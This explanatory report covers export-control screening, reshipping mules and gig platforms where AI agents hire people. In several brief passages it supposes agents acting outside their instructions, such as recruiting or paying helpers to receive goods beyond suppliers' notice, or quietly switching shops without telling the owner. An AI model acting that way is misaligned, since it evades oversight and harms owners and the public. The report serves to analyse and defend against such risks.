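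As with orders for hazardous chemicals, most alerts are false alarms even if the software is good. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a shop receives one million export orders a year and that ten come from listed buyers. Its software detects 90% of listed buyers and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. It then finds nine of the ten, along with

(1,000,000 − 10) × 1% ≈ 10,000

customers who are not on any list. Only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. If the shop raises the threshold, so that false matches fall to 0.1% and detection to 70%, its staff have about 1,000 alerts to review instead of 10,000, but the shop misses three listed buyers instead of one.

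Staff can usually clear a false match by checking a few more details, as banks do. This is easier than judging a doubtful order for a chemical. A shopping agent could supply the details immediately, though the shop would still have to verify them. If the agent of an honest customer with a common name can't supply them, it may buy from another shop without telling the customer.

The 90% detection rate also assumes that listed buyers order under their own names. A listed company that orders through a subsidiary with an unrelated name is no more likely to trigger an alert than any other customer, and lowering the threshold won't help much.

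### Red flags and what counts as knowledge

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists red flags, which are signs that the goods may be going to a place or person the customer has not mentioned. For example, a customer may be reluctant to say what a product is for, order something that doesn't fit its line of business, or turn down installation and training that buyers normally want. It may also name a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges onward transport, as the final destination.

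If an order raises a red flag, the exporter has to find a satisfactory explanation before shipping. If it can't, it should either refuse the order or apply for a licence. When there are no red flags, it can generally rely on what the customer says.

These signs are harder to interpret when an agent is buying. An agent may seem evasive about the purpose of an order because its owner never mentioned one, and it may decline training because it was told to minimise the price. Asking to speak to the owner would resolve many of these cases.

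Many of the end-use rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A shop therefore gains no protection by removing the question about intended use from its order form.

It is less clear what a company knows if only its software has read a message. A buyer's agent might tell a shop's sales agent that some servers are bound for a third country, without any employee at the shop seeing the exchange. The shop would still have the statement in its records, so it would be unwise to rely on the defence that nobody had read it.

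BIS enforces the Entity List on a strict liability basis (BIS notice, Federal Register, 2025), so a company that ships to a listed buyer without the required licence violates the rules even if it didn't know who the buyer was. Ignorance may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026). Exporters therefore have a strong reason to tolerate thousands of false alarms.

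### The Affiliates Rule: screening the buyer's owners

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches, but covered a legally distinct subsidiary only if BIS listed it separately. BIS was concerned that listed companies could evade the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, each of which BIS then had to find and add to the list.

The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, was meant to solve this problem. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. The Treasury has long used a similar test for its sanctions. The rule also applies to companies owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users or by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

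BIS adds together the stakes of different listed parties, even if those parties are unrelated. If listed company A owns 30% of a distributor and listed company B owns 20%, their combined stake reaches the 50% threshold and the distributor is subject to the restrictions, as National Law Review (2026) explains. If BIS treats A more strictly than B, the exporter has to follow the rules for A.

The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If the distributor owns 50% of a warehouse company, that company is covered too, although A and B together have only a 25% economic interest in it (half of 50%). But if B's stake in the distributor were 19% instead of 20%, A and B would together own 49% of the distributor, and neither company would be covered through these holdings. This would be true even if A appointed most of the distributor's directors, because the rule is based on ownership, not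 control. However, BIS advises exporters to be cautious in such cases.

The rule makes screening much harder. The Entity List and the list of military end users include over 3,000 entities, and Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimates that including affiliates probably brings the number well into the tens of thousands. No government list includes all the affiliates, so an exporter has to research its customers' owners or pay a data company to do so. Many countries' company registers don't identify owners.

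BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 245 more licence applications a year. That figure covers only a small part of the burden, because exporters must also research the owners of many customers whose orders turn out not to need a licence. Some exporters that find a listed owner will also drop the sale instead of applying.

The rule was in force for six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two countries had extended their truce. The rule will then return unless BIS postpones it again. In the meantime, the old test of whether a subsidiary is legally distinct applies, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025). The Treasury's 50% test remains in force.

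### Does Red Flag 29 apply during the suspension?

The Affiliates Rule added red flag 29 to the BIS guidance. An exporter that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out how large the owner's stake is. If it can't, it needs whatever licence a sale to the listed owner would require, unless an exception applies.

Law firms have given conflicting impressions of whether this duty survives the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that it continues to apply. The confusion may come from a list of numbered instructions in the suspension notice. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) compared the list with the original rule and noticed that instruction 2, which had added Red Flag 29, was not among those that seemed to be suspended. The firm asked whether this was a typing error.

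Red Flag 29 is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspends the Affiliates Rule's amendments to five parts of the regulations, including part 732, which contains the red flags. It also says that BIS is suspending "all changes" the rule made. The numbered list can't refer to the original rule's instructions, because it goes up to 29 and the original rule had only 17. By Crowell & Moring's own account, the extension also covers part 732.

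Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) points out that exporters' existing due diligence duties continue during the suspension. An exporter still needs a licence if it knows a subsidiary will pass the goods to its listed parent, and under the older guidance it can't ignore signs of this. But it no longer has to apply for a licence merely because it can't work out the size of a listed owner's stake.

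### End-use checks and Megaspeed

An end-use check is an inquiry into what goods are, or will be, used for. BIS can make one before deciding on a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. Its officers normally need the host country's cooperation.

If BIS can't complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, it may put the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters then have extra paperwork and can't use most licence exceptions for that buyer. Being listed doesn't prove that the buyer diverted anything, since the buyer's government may have refused the visit. The Affiliates Rule doesn't cover subsidiaries of companies on the Unverified List, because the subsidiaries haven't failed a check.

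The share of checks that fail is also a poor measure of how often goods are diverted. Officials tend to visit buyers that already worry them, which pushes the failure rate up, and a buyer can pass a check and divert the goods afterwards.

A visit can leave much unresolved, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. US authorities have been investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and soon became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

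| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | US officials visit a Malaysian subsidiary's data centre and find some chips still in their boxes |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for sales records |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials make an on-site check, and Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
| November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List |

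udn's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, relaying a New York Times report, says the boxed chips made officials suspect that some might be destined for China, but the officials had no firm proof. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes the events of 2025 and reports that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

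For more than two years after the first visit, a search for Megaspeed on the Entity List would have found nothing. Screening its owners might not have helped either. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. If Nvidia was right about the shareholders, the Affiliates Rule would probably not have covered Megaspeed even if the rule had been in force.

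Senators from both parties have criticised the delay in listing Megaspeed. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* says that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. It also cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the US had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with China. Even perfect matching software would therefore not stop a shop from selling to companies that some officials consider dangerous.

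In March 2026, US prosecutors brought smuggling charges against three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that makes AI servers. Charges are not convictions, but a seller's screening offers little protection if its own staff are involved in smuggling.

### New rules for chip exporters

A Chinese company could have rented Megaspeed's chips over the internet while the chips stayed in South-East Asia. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre can't see who is using them. Renting them this way was not necessarily illegal, but BIS guidance in May 2025 treated it as a red flag to supply chips to a data centre that trains AI models for companies based in arms-embargoed countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

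The November 2026 rule goes further. It requires a licence if a supplier knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

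The supplier must now look at its customer's customers as well as its own customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre won't provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

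The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts renting them to a restricted company above the threshold, it needs authorisation. This covers changes that a check made only at the time of sale would miss. However, the rule relies heavily on data centres to report changes in their own business, and one that is willing to hide its customers can also give its supplier false records.

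These duties are realistic for chips because a few suppliers sell expensive equipment to a fairly small number of large buyers. A shop that sells thousands of $400 laptops could not ask each customer for a list of everyone who might use the laptop.

### When a domestic buyer exports later

Most of these questions don't arise in a domestic sale, because the seller isn't exporting anything. If a US company buys 20 servers for delivery in Texas and passes every payment and identity check, the shop has little reason to ask where they will go next. The shop is not allowed to complete the sale if it knows that the buyer plans to export them illegally, and it should take notice if the buyer is vague about whether they will stay in the country. If the buyer later sends the servers abroad, it becomes the exporter and has to get any required licence itself.

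The Affiliates Rule leaves this gap open because it covers only foreign companies. If a listed Chinese company owned all of a US company, the rule would not restrict domestic sales to that subsidiary. The subsidiary would still need a licence to send the goods to its parent, but this safeguard relies on the subsidiary applying for one. Customs may notice a false or missing declaration, but it sees only an export by a company it may never have heard of, not the earlier sale.

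Requiring every domestic seller to screen for possible exports would be a heavy burden, since nearly all goods sold domestically stay in the country or leave legally. It makes more sense to ask further questions only for the few products that matter most, as BIS does with advanced chips.

An agent can also accidentally make its owner an exporter. If someone tells an agent to sell ten old laptops to the highest bidder, the winner may live abroad. If that buyer is on the Entity List, the owner is liable for the shipment, even though neither the owner nor the agent recognised the problem. An agent should therefore either run the same export screening as a shop or sell only within its owner's country.

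### Do agents make split orders harder to notice?

A buyer may split a large purchase into many small orders so that no single order looks unusual. Agents remove most of the effort this used to take. They also make the pattern less suspicious, because agents making legitimate purchases sometimes place many small orders too, as Mona did when it ordered supplies for the Stockholm café.

Splitting an order doesn't make each part invisible. If a shop picks 1% of small orders for review at random, the chance that it reviews at least one of 50 is

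1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

But the review achieves little if the employee sees only one of 50 small orders. Sellers therefore need to add up orders by customer, card and delivery address over several months. Agents may make this easier, because a payment token that identifies an agent and its owner's account lets the seller link the orders.

No shop can add up the orders a buyer places with its competitors. A manufacturer can sometimes total them if its distributors report who bought what, and so can an authority that receives reports from several sellers. This is feasible for AI servers because each one is expensive and has a serial number. For cheap components sold by hundreds of shops, nobody is likely to see the total, and automated ordering probably makes large purchases harder to notice.

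## Delivery addresses and reshipping mules

Every parcel needs an address where someone will accept it. An AI agent has no address of its own, so it has to use its owner's or somebody else's. Shops check the address on most orders, but the check only confirms that a carrier can deliver there, not who lives there.

Criminals with stolen cards have used reshipping mules for more than 20 years. Mules receive parcels at home and forward them to someone else, often without knowing they are part of a fraud. These operations are the closest precedent for software that buys goods through strangers.

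### What a valid address proves

When a buyer enters an address, the shop's software usually standardizes it and looks it up in a postal database. A match shows that the address exists and that carriers serve it. The US database can also show that a building seems vacant, or that the address belongs to a business that rents out mailboxes. It doesn't list residents, so the software can't check whether the named buyer lives there.

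The card issuer's check covers only the billing address, and an honest buyer may be having a birthday present sent somewhere else.

Carriers rarely make up for this. Under the U.S. Postal Service's *508 Recipient Services* (2025), a chapter of its mail manual, postal carriers deliver mail as addressed unless someone has given a different order. They can hand it to an employee, a competent member of the addressee's family or anyone authorised to represent the addressee. This helps people who are out when the post arrives, but it makes a successful delivery weak evidence of who ordered the parcel.

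### Signatures, age checks and lockers

A sender can pay for stricter delivery checks. For signed-for mail, the postal worker may ask for photo identification but doesn't always have to. With Restricted Delivery, only the addressee or someone the addressee has authorised in writing can receive the item. Even then, the postal worker checks the recipient against the name on the label, which the buyer supplied.

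Age checks are narrower still. The Postal Service's Adult Signature option requires someone aged 21 or over to accept the parcel, but anyone that age at the address will usually do. In a 2012 study, researchers at the University of North Carolina had people under 21 place 100 online orders for alcohol, and 45 arrived. When couriers tried to verify the recipient's age, the check failed about half the time. The study is old, but its results suggest that identity checks at the door depend on how well the courier carries them out.

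A parcel locker removes the need for someone to accept a delivery at the door. The operator sends a code to a phone or an app, and anyone with the code can open the compartment. An agent can receive the code, but someone still has to go to the locker. The operator knows which account received the code, but not necessarily who collected the parcel. Lockers have size limits, so they suit a laptop better than a piece of laboratory equipment, and the recipient usually has a few days to collect the parcel.

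### Private mailboxes and parcel forwarders

Renting a private mailbox in the US requires more proof of identity than having a parcel sent to a house. The businesses that rent out these mailboxes, called commercial mail receiving agencies, numbered nearly 12,000 in February 2025 and had over 1.6 million registered customers.

Each mailbox customer must complete Form 1583, the U.S. Postal Service's *Application for Delivery of Mail Through Agent*. It asks for a home address, a government-issued photo ID and a second document that confirms the address. The customer signs in front of the agency's staff or a notary, in person or over live video. If the box is for a company, one of its officers must sign. Software therefore can't rent a mailbox in its own name, although the video option makes the check vulnerable to deepfakes, which also worry banks.

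The rules became stricter in July 2023. The U.S. Postal Service's *Commercial Mail Receiving Agencies* (2023) requires agencies to enter each customer's details and copies of their documents into a central database, and to certify every quarter that the records are current. Agencies must refuse customers whose applications don't match their documents. The Chief Postal Inspector can order an agency to withhold mail from a customer suspected of certain crimes, and agencies can report suspicious activity confidentially.

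Parcel forwarders must follow the same rules. A forwarder gives customers abroad a US address, receives their purchases and sends them on, which may be the only way to buy from a shop that doesn't ship to their country. One forwarder, Shipito, has customers complete the form, according to its *Instructions*. The forwarder must also record where it sends the mail. It knows who the customer is and where the parcel is going next, while the shop sees only a warehouse address.

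The definition of a mail receiving agency also includes individuals who mainly reship mail for others. A mule who reships a lot of mail might therefore be legally required to register and collect two forms of identification from the criminals she works for, though she is unlikely to know this if she believes she has an ordinary job.

How well the rules work depends on the records. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Management of Commercial Mail Receiving Agencies* (2025) reports that the Postal Service had uploaded an estimated 39% of the data by February 2025. In a random sample of 205 records of the agencies' own applications to operate, auditors found that 14 applications were missing and 133 of the other 191 were outdated. The Postal Service had therefore not kept good records of the businesses it relies on to check identities. The sample doesn't measure how many mailboxes have a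 false name attached, because it covered the agencies rather than their customers.

An earlier audit, in 2018, found that people engaged in illegal activity frequently rented private mailboxes to hide their identity or location. Better supervision would not be very expensive. The inspector general put the cost of administering the system, including the new database, at about $5.2 million over two years, or about $1.60 per customer per year. The Postal Service collects no fee for the system and disagreed with a recommendation to recover these costs.

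The Postal Service also initially rejected a recommendation for better controls on local staff. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Audit Resolution Letter* (2026) closed that recommendation and two others in March 2026, after the Postal Service described actions it had taken or planned. The letter does not show that the database is now complete.

A shop can learn that an address belongs to a mailbox agency, but the Postal Service won't tell it who rents the box. The shop could refuse all such addresses, but that would also turn away small businesses, frequent travellers and people hiding from a violent former partner. For most goods, it makes more sense to ask a few more questions about expensive or risky orders. Neither approach helps against a mule, because a mule receives parcels at an ordinary home.

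### Seven reshipping operations

The US Postal Inspection Service described reshipping scams as early as 2004. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015), the first large study, analysed records from seven reshipping websites that operated between 2010 and 2015. The researchers, one of whom was an FBI agent, worked closely with the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service but did not deal directly with the criminals or the mules.

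All seven sites sold reshipping as a service. The person who recruited the mules was usually not the person who bought the goods.

| Role | Part in the scheme | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs a website that imitates a shipping company, recruits mules and rents them out | Up to half the value of the goods, or a flat fee of $50 to $70 per parcel |
| Buyer | Orders goods with stolen cards and resells them, mostly abroad | The resale price, minus the operator's fee and postage |
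| Mule | Receives parcels at home, repacks them and sends them on | Usually no pay, and a risk of identity theft or prosecution |
| Cardholder | Owns the stolen card | Time spent disputing the payment, and sometimes money |
| Merchant | Ships the goods, unaware of the fraud | The goods, the postage and a chargeback fee |

The operators' high fees suggest that reliable people with addresses were scarce. A stolen card is worth little to someone abroad who can't turn it into goods, so buyers were willing to give up as much as half the value.

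The researchers had different records for different sites, including messages, postage labels and the documents that mules had uploaded. For four sites, they had logs of individual parcels.

| Site | Period covered | Parcels | Cardholders | Buyers | Mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 months | 1,960 | 1,184 | 49 | Incomplete |
| B | 9 months | 1,493 | 963 | 71 | Incomplete |
| C | 9 months | 5,996 | 4,208 | 108 | 881 |
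| F | 2 months | 991 | 722 | 41 | 53 |

Site C, the largest, handled more than 20 parcels a day. Its mules handled nearly seven each over the whole period, compared with almost 19 each at site F. More than half of site C's parcels contained Apple products, mostly iPhones, and its buyers defrauded 233 online shops.

### Why mules lasted about a month

A mule typically applied for what looked like a part-time job from home and uploaded copies of a passport or driving licence. Parcels began to arrive a few days later. The operator stopped replying about 30 days after the first parcel arrived, just as the mule expected to be paid.

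Hao and colleagues followed the messages one mule sent to an operator. Two days after signing up, the mule asked when the first payment would arrive. The mule asked again on day 30, when the operator promised payment by the end of Monday, and on day 35, when the operator said all remaining parcels had to go out first. On day 36 the mule asked once more and got no answer. The researchers found other complaints like this and no message showing that any mule had been paid.

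The operators' finances help explain why. Site A promised its mules $2,500 a month. Paying that to each of site C's 881 mules for one month would have cost about $2.2 million. The goods with a usable recorded value were worth $4.5 million in total, so even a 50% commission would have brought in only about $2.3 million, nearly all of which would have gone to the mules.

Because operators didn't pay the mules, they had to recruit constantly. Site C needed about three new mules a day. Some mules also kept the goods, often enough that operators had a compensation policy. If a mule with no record of problems stole a parcel, the buyer could get free shipping for the next one or up to 15% of the item's value, but the buyer got nothing if the authorities intercepted the parcel.

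The researchers suggest that operators may have targeted people who were short of work, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the ten states with the most mules per resident, six had unemployment above the national average and four had unemployment below it.

### Three matching names and $1.8 billion

The study's best-known figures are $7.3 million a year for one operation and $1.8 billion a year for all operations combined. Both measure the value of the goods at US prices, not what operators earned, and one is much more reliable than the other.

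The smaller figure is for site C. The researchers used the growth in the site's parcel numbers to estimate that it would handle 9,009 parcels in a year, then multiplied this by typical prices for each kind of product. The same method gave $1.8 million for site A. These estimates are based closely on the records, so they are probably about right.

For the total, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. Someone who wants to know how many fish are in a lake can catch and mark 100, release them, and later catch another 100. If ten of the second catch have marks, then about a tenth of all the fish do, so the lake holds about 1,000. In general, with catches of n₁ and n₂ and m animals in both, the population is about

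N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here the "fish" were cardholders. Over seven months, 761 appeared in site A's records and 3,569 in site C's. Three appeared in both, meaning that the names were identical and the purchases were less than a month apart. This gives

N = (761 × 3,569) / 3 ≈ 905,000

cardholders in seven months, or about 1.55 million a year. At an average loss of $1,157 each, the total is $1.8 billion.

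The estimate depends heavily on those three matches. With six, it would have been $0.9 billion. If chance alone determined the number of matches, a 95% confidence interval would run from about $0.6 billion to $8.7 billion.

The method also assumes that every stolen card was equally likely to appear on either site. If a buyer used a whole batch of cards through a single site, there would be fewer matches and the estimate would be too high. The estimate would be too low if two different people with the same name counted as a match. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that not all the assumptions hold but expect the effect to be negligible, which seems too confident for a calculation based on three people.

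Reaching $1.8 billion would take roughly 250 operations the size of site C, or about 45 that each handled close to 50,000 parcels a year, a size the researchers had heard of. The total is therefore possible, but it is not a measurement.

No recent official figure shows the full cost of reshipping fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted 516 reshipping complaints in 2021, with losses of about $630,000. The true cost must be far higher, because merchants and cardholders report card fraud without knowing that a mule was involved. In 2025, IC3 received over a million complaints of all kinds, and fraud that used the internet cost victims over $17.7 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, but the share that involved reshipping is unknown.

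### How carriers could stop the second parcel

A merchant's best chance to refuse the order comes before it ships the goods. Hao and colleagues looked instead at the second journey, from the mule to the buyer, and proposed that carriers look for three signs:

- **Tracking.** Someone in another country checks a parcel's progress more often than the sender or recipient does.
- **Postage.** One account pays for labels that many unrelated senders use, or parcels from many senders all go to the same place.
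- **Destination.** The parcel is going to one of the few areas where buyers collect their goods. On each of the three sites with data on this, at least 85% of labels were for Moscow and its surroundings.

None of these signs proves fraud, and an honest parcel forwarder's customers could easily trigger the first. The researchers therefore suggest combining the signs into a risk score, holding the highest-scoring parcels before they leave the country, and letting law enforcement inspect them. Merchants could then recover stolen goods. The worst-affected merchants could pay for the inspections, which would probably cost far less than the stolen goods.

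The researchers did not test these proposals, so there is no detection or false-alarm rate. The destinations are also out of date, because FedEx and UPS suspended shipments to Russia in 2022 and buyers there have probably found other routes.

Checks on postage also require the carrier to recognise a genuine label. *USPS Inspector General Issues Alert on Counterfeit Postage*, from EcommerceBytes, reports that the Postal Service's inspector general issued a heavily redacted alert in April 2026 about a deficiency in detecting counterfeit labels.

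### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

More recently, North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed American identities. US employers normally mail laptops to new remote employees, so the workers needed paid recipients in the US.

The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes a scheme that Christina Chapman helped run from her home. It used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept many of the laptops running at her home, so that the work seemed to come from the US, and shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, including some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated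 identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

Each laptop reached a real address where someone was expecting it. The employers had checked identities that belonged to real Americans, but evidently did not confirm that the person receiving the laptop was the person they had hired. Handing over the laptop in person, or using a delivery service that checks the recipient's photo ID, would have made the scheme much harder to run.

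Comparing addresses would also have helped. At least 139 devices passed through one household, but each employer saw only its own. As with orders split between shops, only a party that sees many senders' parcels, such as a carrier, could have noticed the pattern.

Chapman's case was one of many. SecurityWeek reports that the US had disrupted 29 laptop farms and was offering rewards of up to $15 million for information on North Koreans involved in such schemes. It estimates that North Korea's IT workers bring in between $250 million and $600 million a year from all their work, including jobs that didn't depend on a laptop farm.

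Chapman's sentence included a judgment of $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help, according to Fortune. That is about 1% of what the scheme brought in. But she was paid and kept going for years, whereas the mules in the 2015 study lasted a month. She also had much more to hide when investigators arrived. A photograph in The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* shows notes on the laptops identifying the company and stolen identity that went with each one.

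### What AI agents change

AI makes it easier to find mules and keep in touch with them, because a language model can write job adverts and answer applicants in fluent English at any hour. Earlier research that Hao and colleagues cite suggests that recruiting mules is the bottleneck in online fraud.

Messaging was probably never as much of an obstacle. One of the seven sites had 11,596 messages over 12 months, about 32 a day, which one person could have handled. Automation therefore saves an established criminal group some wages, but it matters more to someone working alone or to an agent acting outside its instructions.

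It is unclear how much of this already happens. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the FBI's report on 2025 was its first to include a section on AI-related scams, with 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses. Those complaints were roughly 2% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, but the figure doesn't measure the use of mules in particular.

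Software can't make a mule reliable. She may keep the laptop, go to the police or simply stop answering. Suppose, to invent a figure, that there is a 5% chance of this with each parcel. The chance that all seven of a typical mule's parcels get through is then

0.95^7 ≈ 70%

For a single parcel, it is 95%. Unreliable mules therefore limit a business that ships thousands of parcels more than they limit someone who needs only one. This makes the 2015 study less reassuring about an agent that needs a particular item only once.

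An agent with money might keep its mules longer by paying them, since the operators lost theirs largely because they didn't pay. Agents can also hire people for errands on open marketplaces, which removes some of the need to deceive anyone. Chapman's case suggests that a paid helper can last much longer, although this leaves more evidence in one place.

Most reshipping scams give the cardholder, the merchant and the unpaid mule a reason to complain. If an agent buys something with its owner's money and pays a helper to receive it, the owner, merchant and helper have lost nothing. This hardly matters for ordinary goods, since paying a neighbour to take in a parcel is legal. For hazardous goods, it makes the supplier's own checks more important, because they don't depend on a victim reporting the purchase.

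Agents will also make one proposed warning sign, frequent tracking checks from abroad, less useful. An honest owner's agent may check on her parcel several times a day from a data centre in another country, which looks much like a foreign buyer monitoring a mule's deliveries. Carriers could reduce the confusion somewhat by recognising agents that sign their traffic.

Finally, an agent could make its own owner a mule. If she asks it to find her part-time work from home, it may answer a convincing advert for a shipping assistant and send a copy of her passport. According to Hao and colleagues, applicants to reshipping sites were exposed to identity theft even if they never shipped a parcel. An agent should therefore ask its owner before sending anyone her identity documents, and check that the employer exists using contact details found outside the advert.

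## Hiring people online to act for an agent

Reshipping gangs used fake jobs to find people who could receive parcels at their addresses. An agent with money can instead advertise an errand and pay someone to run it, which is usually legal. The worker can show identification at a counter, sign for a parcel or carry it across town. But the worker also learns something about the order, and can refuse to help or go to the police.

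### From advert to payment

On an ordinary gig platform such as Fiverr or Upwork, an agent works through its owner's account. The owner has to give the agent a login or a payment card, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on criminal liability. The agent can then message workers, fill in forms and pay, and to the worker it looks like any other client.

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman in February 2026 specifically for agents. They can use it through a programming interface (API) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. People can use the website. Hiring someone works roughly like this:

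1. The agent posts a task with a location, a price and the proof it wants. It can also search workers' profiles and book someone directly.
2. Workers apply, and the agent or its owner chooses one.
3. The platform holds the payment in escrow, so neither side has the money until the client approves the work.
4. The worker does the task and sends the proof, often a photograph.
5. The client approves the proof, and the platform pays the worker.

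On its homepage, RentAHuman gives collecting a package as an example task. It tells clients to check a worker's "profile verification" before choosing, but the page mentions no check on the client. The worker's verification may not mean much. According to Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*, verified status cost $9.99 a month in February and came with a blue tick and a higher place in the listings. KlawWorker, a little-known rival, has three levels of identity check for workers and lets the agent choose the minimum level.

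These platforms mainly check the worker, whereas a bank checks the customer who gives the orders. A card payment would still identify the client, but in February workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet to be paid.

### What 303 task offers showed

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, were the first to measure the platform. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible task offers. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through the API or MCP instead of the website.

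Posting through an API doesn't prove that an AI model wrote the offers, because a person can use an API too. Some accounts behaved like software. One posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart, and some offers asked for results at an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use, but an ordinary script could do both. An agent that operates a browser would appear among the 204 website offers, so the number of automated offers could be higher than 99.

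Two people independently judged whether each offer was relevant to security, then sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Offers | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as another person |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to check its opening hours |
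| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The paper's summary gives $25 per worker as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all offers, including harmless ones. The definition of abuse is also broad. One offer that the coders marked as security-relevant was for delivering an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Krook quotes what appears to be the same offer, in which the task was to bring the agent's owner a cold Pepsi.

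Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules to catch signs of abuse, such as requests to open accounts or to move the conversation off the platform. The rules flagged 52 offers, 51 of them abusive. This result is weaker than it seems because they wrote the rules after labelling the offers and tested them on the same offers. Posters could also reword their requests to avoid the rules. Still, the rules cost almost nothing to run, and Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that the platform screened offers at all.

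Several of the paper's figures conflict.

| Quantity | One figure | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive offers | 35, the sum of the six classes | 51, in the test of the rules |
| Offers that require physical presence | 14, which is 4.6% of 303 | 8.3%, which would be 25 |
| Applications from workers | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| Places filled | 295 of 12,049, or 2.4% | 0.8% |

The two counts of abuse can't cover the same offers. One rule, for offers with many places at low pay, matched 34 offers that the test counted as abusive. But five of the 35 offers in the six classes were for only one worker each, so at most 30 could have matched that rule. Between 12% and 17% of offers were abusive, depending on the count. For applications, the lower figure is more credible because it matches the paper's own breakdown by channel.

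The reported agreement between the coders is also too high. Mehta and Deshkumar give it as a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also report 24 disagreements, which means that the coders agreed on 92.1% of offers. If each coder marked about 17% of offers as abusive, chance alone would produce 71.8% agreement, so

κ = (0.921 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.72

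This would be no higher than about 0.84, whatever the share of abusive offers. A kappa of 0.72 is still reasonable agreement, so this matters less than the uncertainty over how many offers were abusive.

The most important finding is probably that clients filled very few places. Even on the higher figure, 39 out of 40 places had no worker. The paper says at one point that 97.4% of offers were at least partly filled, but that figure comes from dividing 295 places by 303 offers.

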